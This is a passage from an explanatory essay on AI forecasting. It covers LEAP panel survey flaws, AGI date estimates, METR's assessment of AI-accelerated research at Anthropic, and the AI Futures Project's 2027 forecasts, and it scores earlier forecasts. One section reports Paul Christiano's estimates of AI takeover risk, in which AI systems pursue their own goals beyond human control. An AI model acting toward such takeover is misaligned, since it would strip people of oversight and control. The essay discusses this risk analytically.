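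*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous forum writer titotal, shows why the two numbers can differ. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the vote for "rapid" is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%, well above her own 20%. Nobody knows how many panelists reasoned like this. At least one superforecaster admitted to having misread the question, and others probably did too, since the scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages.

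The Forecasting Research Institute changed the report, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panelists, and revised its public announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Its researchers defended the question, arguing that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" unless someone decides in 2030 whether it occurred, and that a vote of the panel is one way to do this. They also pointed out that the report's main findings did not depend on this one item out of 18. Both points are fair, but this item was the closest to what most readers wanted to know, and the corrected figure doesn't measure how likely the experts think rapid progress is. titotal suggested asking panelists first for their own probability and then, separately, for the vote they expect, so that readers could use the first answer and the institute could score the second.

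### AGI dates and the later waves

In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. This question also depends on a future vote, but the answers are probabilities.

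The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability at 80%. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

The panel's even chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI comes this century, which the panel considers 80% likely. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore only 40%. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, with an even chance reached in the late 2050s. This method is rough because it multiplies medians from separate questions. The 20% chance by 2039 includes any chance of AGI by the end of 2029.

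The panel therefore agrees with Russell that AGI will take longer than most company heads say, even though the panel's definition is easier to meet and leaves out robots. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a similar date. The experts it surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. The definitions differ too much for an exact comparison, but many experts still give about the same date after 13 years of rapid progress.

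Unlike a series of separate samples, a panel can show how individuals change their minds. The institute asked in 2025, and again in the eighth wave, how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and 9 a "technology of the millennium". Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Over nine months, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point, so some people reacted to the same news in opposite ways.

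Two further waves followed in the summer of 2026. In the ninth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release because the company had already released the models. Rules that make a forecast easy to score can exclude events that policymakers would care about just as much.

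Many of the newer questions are conditional. The median expert puts the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. For the tenth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives American life expectancy in 2100 as 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress. Such pairs help planners see which outcomes depend on the speed of AI progress. But at most one of the two conditions will come true, so at most one forecast in each pair can be tested.

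### Does knowledge of AI make someone a good forecaster of it?

Grace and colleagues write that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". They note that specialists in other subjects have often forecast poorly, and that nobody has an established method for making such judgments. Their respondents also disagreed so widely that most of them must be wrong. Sarma and colleagues add that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

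AI researchers also seem to have underestimated progress in mathematics. A newer survey, from December 2024, covered more than 1,000 of them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 seems to have come about 28 years before that date, though its formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

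Grace and colleagues still think it is worth asking researchers, because researchers know the current systems and have seen earlier obstacles overcome. Other forecasting methods are no better. Formal models of AI progress, which calculate a date from explicit assumptions, have produced medians ranging from 2052 to beyond 3000. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found that each group had different weaknesses and none was especially reliable. It concluded that the forecasts neither establish nor rule out that AGI will come soon.

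The other argument for surveys is that averaging cancels individual mistakes. It does, but only the mistakes that people do not share. If each of n forecasters has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average's error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors of 339 experts were independent, the typical error of their average would be about 5% of one person's. With a modest correlation of 0.25 between their errors, it would be about 50%, and ten times as many experts would barely reduce it. AI researchers read the same papers and use the same models, so their errors are probably correlated. The 13-year jump in their forecasts over 14 months is what one would expect if they had all been surprised by the same thing. Todd, who sits on the panel, also found that experts and superforecasters had mostly erred in the same direction since early 2025,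 by expecting too little from AI, though the experts came closer.

That last detail is some evidence that knowing the subject helps with short-range forecasts, but much weaker evidence that it helps with forecasts about 2040. LEAP's designers hope to identify the panelists who do best on the early questions and then see what those people expect in the long run. This will work only if people who forecast well one year ahead also forecast well three or fifteen years ahead. The institute plans to run the panel until at least mid-2028. By then it will have the answers to its questions about 2027 and can check whether the people who did well on one-year forecasts also did well on forecasts two and a half years ahead.

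## What do leading forecasters now expect for 2027 to 2030, and who disagrees?

In spring 2026, the LEAP panel's median answers implied about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. By November, several well-known forecasters thought AI might well take over AI research in 2027. Much of this shift followed a METR study of how fast Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its AI.

### METR's study of Anthropic

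A small METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not be surprising.

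The measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken roughly two years. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

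METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic researchers saw "signs of life".

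Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to protect information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

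Ajeya Cotra points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR's reasons for the 80% figure are among the redactions. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study or see the unredacted version. Outsiders can partly check the doubling against public benchmark scores, but they have to trust METR's account of its cause, and forecasts of self-accelerating research depend mainly on that cause.

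Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR read the private version and calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

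The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold. Under the policy, progress is "dramatically accelerated" when capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but judges it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold.

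### From a faster pace to a date in 2027

Five days after METR's study came out, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It estimated that AI was now multiplying the overall pace of progress by 1.7. (Progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7.) That put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

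All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. An SAR exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The authors also see a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

They used several methods to reach a date for the SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
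|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in people's own reports of how much AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many of its research tasks are at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
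| Use Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming better software alone can keep progress accelerating | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates may be too late. On the other hand, people may overstate how much AI helps them. The full model includes further automation, which is partly why its date is earlier. Also requiring the model to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved its date later.

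The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of them extrapolate from about a year of progress at one company, Anthropic, and several use numbers that Anthropic or its staff produced. If that progress was unusual, most of the dates will be wrong in the same direction, and averaging them would not correct the error.

The February date needs particular care. Under the group's August settings, even the most aggressive version of the model, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Keeping only the runs that match that speed-up shows what the model implies if the estimate is right, but doesn't test the estimate. To move from a 4% chance to even odds, someone would need evidence 24 times as likely with the speed-up as without it (4/96 × 24 = 1). METR's published evidence is hardly that strong, since it is consistent with either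 a doubling or a much smaller speed-up.

More likely, the August model was wrong, as Lifland and his co-authors also think. They examined several explanations but reached no strong conclusion, and warned that they had rushed out the new analysis and might have made errors. That is a good reason to take 2027 seriously as a possibility, but not to trust a date precise to the month.

The condition that there is no slowdown also matters, because a slowdown is a real possibility. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow the pace of improvement. If a forecaster gives an SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, but sees a 25% chance of a slowdown big enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 45%. That forecaster could agree with the group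 about the technology and still bet against an SAR in 2027. If a slowdown does happen, nobody will be able to score the original forecast.

### How the group's dates have moved

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the explosive phase of progress was 2028. The group's later updates mostly track a milestone called the Automated Coder. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. That milestone should come before an SAR, because research involves more than coding.

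| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November, Lifland joined the others in expecting an SAR in 2027. His November date for the harder milestone was more than two years earlier than his August date for the easier one.

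Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. METR had revised its task time horizons, and new models continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. After seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do, Kokotajlo also judged that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of only one year, down from three.

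This second kind of judgment bothered the group, and by August it had found other ways to set the date. Its favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

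log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

and gives May 2028. The calculation is easy to follow, but the starting number is hard to measure. METR had tried in an experiment that put the uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. If the uplift in August had been 1.2 instead of 2, the same formula would have given May 2029.

METR (2026) reported in February that many developers now refused to take part in the experiment because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure the time they spent on each task.

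The August forecasts had wide ranges. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland gave the same probabilities for June 2027 and October 2070. An SAR in 2027 would therefore be surprising under Lifland's August forecast, but it would not show that his forecast was badly wrong.

Other people have changed their minds just as quickly. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, host Rob Wiblin says he recorded a video about why many experts' timelines had grown longer, but opinion swung back before he could publish it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, then two months later called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession".

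### Paul Christiano and Dwarkesh Patel

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and previously led the US government's AI Safety Institute. Before that, he led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but speaks about AI risk as a private citizen.

In November he opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto with what he called his most important sentence, that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his explanation that in a takeover, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one who tried to stop the US military. Christiano put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped that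 governments would intervene and lower it.

Christiano gave shorter-term numbers a few days later in an interview published by Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*). He saw about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. By superintelligence he meant systems much better than people at almost everything, which people would have little chance of controlling. He thought the risk of a takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.

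*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) takes its headline from Christiano's estimate, but he was choosing between two orders of magnitude and may not have meant exactly 10%. His figures are consistent, since a constant risk of 21% a year would add up to 50% over three years, and he thinks much of the risk lies beyond the first year. Even if AI development continues at full speed, he thinks the odds are about two to one against superintelligence arriving within the year. He wants to act now because the danger would be so great and because he thinks companies could not protect a superintelligence from theft. He wants them to pause work on better algorithms until they can.

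Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who conducted the interview, would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. He thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months.

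Patel reached this view after watching AI advance in fields where it can check its answers, such as mathematics. If AI research can advance in the same way, he argues, automation could produce many years of progress in one. His change of mind does not independently confirm the AI Futures Project's forecast, because his evidence included METR's study and one of the people who helped him with the essay, Thomas Larsen, co-wrote *AI 2027*.

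### The case for slower change

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, much later than Kokotajlo's. The two discussed their forecasts on Patel's podcast at the end of November. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives more than 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027.

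The two disagree less than the 13-year gap between their medians suggests. On the question about 2029, their probabilities differ by a factor of about two and a half. Both said that this was not a huge difference, and that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan. Erdil also thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

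Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, takes a position between the two. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He thinks they are overreacting to METR's study after paying too little attention to earlier signs. He points out that small changes in the rate of an exponential process can greatly change when things happen.

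Other critics question whether progress has sped up. In the spring, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than Opus, its previous largest. Based only on Anthropic's public models, one could argue that Mythos brought a single jump in ability, after which progress continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that this argument was valid until METR added scores from unreleased models, which show further fast progress.

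The difference matters a great deal for 2027. A one-time jump worth eight months of progress keeps AI eight months ahead of the old trend. If the pace instead doubled in October 2025, AI was 12 months ahead by October 2026 and will be 24 months ahead by October 2027.

The scores may reflect both a jump and faster progress. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay accepts that METR's data rule out a jump alone. But the graph has so few models that choosing which ones to include can change the slope considerably, and METR's own range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses supports this criticism. The published data are good evidence that progress sped up, but weak evidence about whether it doubled.

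Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several trend lines predicted held-back data on four measures of AI ability. By April 2026, three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Such an improvement may speed up progress only for a while, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could keep accelerating it.

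Other sceptics accept that progress in the laboratory is rapid but expect society to change slowly. Before METR's study, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's economic effects would take decades. The study has little bearing on their argument because it measured how quickly one company improved its benchmark scores, and METR says the link between those scores and broader real-world ability is uncertain.

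The recent record gives some reason to discount the slower forecasts, because Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic about the past 18 months, unlike most experts and superforecasters. But some sceptics could be right even if progress is fast. Erdil's 20% leaves room for an intelligence explosion, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about what happens after a capability exists.

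### Can current methods produce a full AI researcher?

Stuart Russell thinks AGI still requires several major breakthroughs. Patel has similarly argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still thinks it is naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work.

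Russell and Patel can agree on this and still give different dates, because Patel thinks AI itself may soon do the research that produces the missing abilities. If he is right, the missing breakthroughs need not take decades. If that research depends on skills that today's methods cannot teach AI, people will have to make the breakthroughs, as Russell assumes.

Progress in mathematics partly supports Patel, as AI went from having solved few open problems to hundreds within months. But a computer can check a formal proof immediately and inexpensively, while a new idea about training an AI may require an expensive experiment, and the result may not show whether the idea will work at a larger scale. Choosing which question to study is even harder to check. The models that failed to design useful evaluations for METR faced this kind of task, but Kinniment and colleagues also found rapid improvement,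 so the weakness may not last.

### How quickly will people adopt it?

A reader who uses AI every day at work asked Patel whether he had a "real job", because the reader was not seeing such dramatic change. The complaint is fair for most workplaces, but it applies less to AI companies, where staff can use unreleased models and far more computing power, and build the tools they use.

Surveys show a gap of this kind. In May, METR (2026) found that respondents' median estimate was that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the measure. Asked the same question about three dates, they recalled a factor of 1.3 for March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR found tentative reasons to think that even these figures may be too high. By contrast, Anthropic staff now informally report a 12-fold increase from internal models, according to Cotra.

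Adoption outside the AI companies therefore has little effect on whether an SAR arrives in 2027, because only one company has to use the SAR. It matters much more for Erdil's forecast of 2040 and Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades. Slow adoption could still delay AI research if disappointing sales left companies unable to pay for more chips. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. One possible answer is that a company cannot earn money from models it has not released, but investors may not wait indefinitely for that revenue.

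### Can AI research speed itself up?

This is the disagreement that most affects the dates for 2027 to 2030. Cotra's calculation shows how large a claim METR's estimate makes. Better AI comes from two sources, better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve by more than twice the old rate to double progress overall. When algorithms supply a share s of the old progress, the required increase is

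(1 + s) / s

which is 3 if s is one half and 2.5 if s is two thirds. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so a two- to threefold increase in the rate of discovery requires four to nine times as much labour. Researchers need still more labour to keep up the new pace as they use up the easier ideas, so she arrives at about ten times as much. This would be as if every researcher at Anthropic did ten days' work each day.

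A tenfold increase is far above what well-informed outsiders believed a few months earlier. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold increase very unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher there, had privately estimated about 1.7 times. Under Cotra's formula, 1.7 times the labour would make algorithms improve about 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

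The same simple model therefore fits both the modest expectations and the dramatic result only if AI's help to Anthropic's researchers grew enormously within months. The staff's 12-fold figure suggests that it did, but Redwood Research distrusted this sort of self-report in the spring, when Anthropic's staff were reporting a factor of four. If the help grew much less than that figure suggests, either AI did not cause most of the acceleration or the acceleration was less than a doubling.

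Even a tenfold increase would not guarantee an explosion. Each improvement in AI makes research faster, but it also uses up an idea and leaves harder ones. Whether progress is explosive or steady depends on whether each doubling of AI's ability takes less or more time than the one before. If the next doubling takes six months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 19 months. If each takes 10% longer instead, ten take about eight years.

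Cotra thinks further acceleration is a reasonable default expectation, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her formula assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If many ideas can only be tested on large numbers of chips, faster researchers will spend more time waiting for results, and the ratio will rise. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but the evidence Anthropic redacted includes the details of the bottlenecks.

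## How well have AI forecasts done at one year and at three?

Nobody can score the forecasts for 2027 to 2030 yet, but many older AI forecasts now have outcomes. The best evidence on one-year forecasts comes from a survey about 2025, whose median forecasts were close on several benchmark scores but far too low on revenue. The best evidence at about three years comes from a 2022 tournament, whose participants gave low probabilities to what AI later achieved. The one-year forecasts look better, but different people answered different questions, so the longer time span may explain only part of the difference.

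### The survey about 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a publication that follows AI progress, asked people to predict the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI worked with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the 421 responses. Five questions were about the best score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score (after o3) | Median forecast | Result |
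|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the code that the model starts with scores 0 and human experts score 1. The scores in brackets include o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open. About two thirds of the respondents answered after the announcement, so they could take o3's jump on FrontierMath into account.

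Measured from the scores after o3, the median forecast gain was about 95% of the year's actual gain on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 74% on OSWorld and 57% on Cybench. On SWE-bench, it was nearly twice the actual gain. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close" when the result stood at 66.3%, before a correction raised it to 72.6%.

The largest miss was on revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true figure for December 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI attributes the miss mostly to the extraordinary growth that followed, but the outdated starting figure also contributed. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would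 have given nearly $22 billion from the correct start and closed about half of the gap, measured as a ratio.

Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, however. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers of its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is

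(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

which is slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, and the outcomes depended on one company's decisions. A fourth question, about persuasion, never got an answer because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework in April 2025. Even within a year, a company can abolish the thing that people were forecasting.

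These respondents were unusual in that most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the group's staff who shared their names, Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. These are good placings, but they are little evidence of whether the group's dates for superintelligence are right, because respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later scored about equally well on the one-year questions.

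The AI Digest ran the survey again in January 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The questions don't resolve until the end of December, so there are no final results yet. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), one forecaster's interim check of ten separate predictions for the year, found by mid-August that one had apparently already failed. That prediction was an 80% chance that AI without special training would not play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. In May a Claude model finished one Pokémon game after months of play, and in June a newer one finished another in about 50 hours. The prediction scores 0.64, though even a well-calibrated forecaster should expect one in five predictions made at 80% to fail.

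### Where *AI 2027* was too fast

The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 erred in the other direction. It made many measurable predictions for the rest of that year. The following February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the actual pace of change with the pace in each prediction and estimated that progress overall had been about 65% as fast as predicted. A preliminary update in July, based on more data, raised the estimate to about 75%.

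The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75% even in February, and the median prediction was at 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo consider those figures less informative.

The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. A leading company's valuation reached $500 billion by October, not by June as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. The group's original graph of task time horizons contained an error, so the horizons grew at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which curve is used as the prediction.

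Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace, such as its description of AI agents that act as personal assistants but struggle to find many users. They were grading their own work, and loose descriptions are the easiest to grade generously. For example, they counted a passage about coding agents that take instructions through workplace chat programs as right in spirit, although they did not think people used the agents that way very much.

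If progress is slower than the scenario assumes, the delay is longer for events later in the scenario. An event set for January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 32 months at 65% of the scenario's pace and happen in December 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months and happen in August 2027. An event set for December 2027 would move to May 2029 at 65% of the pace, or November 2028 at 75%.

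The scenario was faster than Kokotajlo's own median forecast, so the 65% figure doesn't measure how wrong the authors' beliefs were. It also hasn't been a stable guide. By November 2026 the group thought AI's contribution to research was ahead of the scenario, an outcome that was very unlikely under its August model.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. In it, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the questions had known outcomes by mid-2025.

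Four of the AI outcomes surprised both groups. One came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The other three were scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table gives the probability each group had given each result, and the resulting Brier score.

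| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score | Domain experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' score is (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. If AI had not reached gold level by 2025, the same forecast would have scored 0.0005.

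These scores look somewhat worse than they should because the thresholds, such as the MATH score that AI reached, were taken from the later results rather than set in 2022. Each row uses the probability p that a forecaster gave to a result at least as high as the real one, so the event happened in every row. For a well-calibrated forecaster, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of (1 − p)² is one third. Compared with 0.33 rather than the usual 0.25, the domain experts did poorly and the superforecasters very poorly.

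Domain experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI questions, but across the whole tournament, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic about technology than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI scores may therefore be partly due to general optimism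 about their own subject, as well as knowledge of it.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and another that continued the current trend. Such rules suit rare events and slow-moving quantities, which were the subject of many of the questions. Assuming no change would have failed on AI benchmarks. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the rule that continued the trend.

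### A Millennium Prize Problem in a year

One of the LEAP panel's forecasts fits badly with the idea that one-year forecasts are safe. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation, set a $1 million prize for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts' median estimate was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 10% or less and a quarter said 50% or more.

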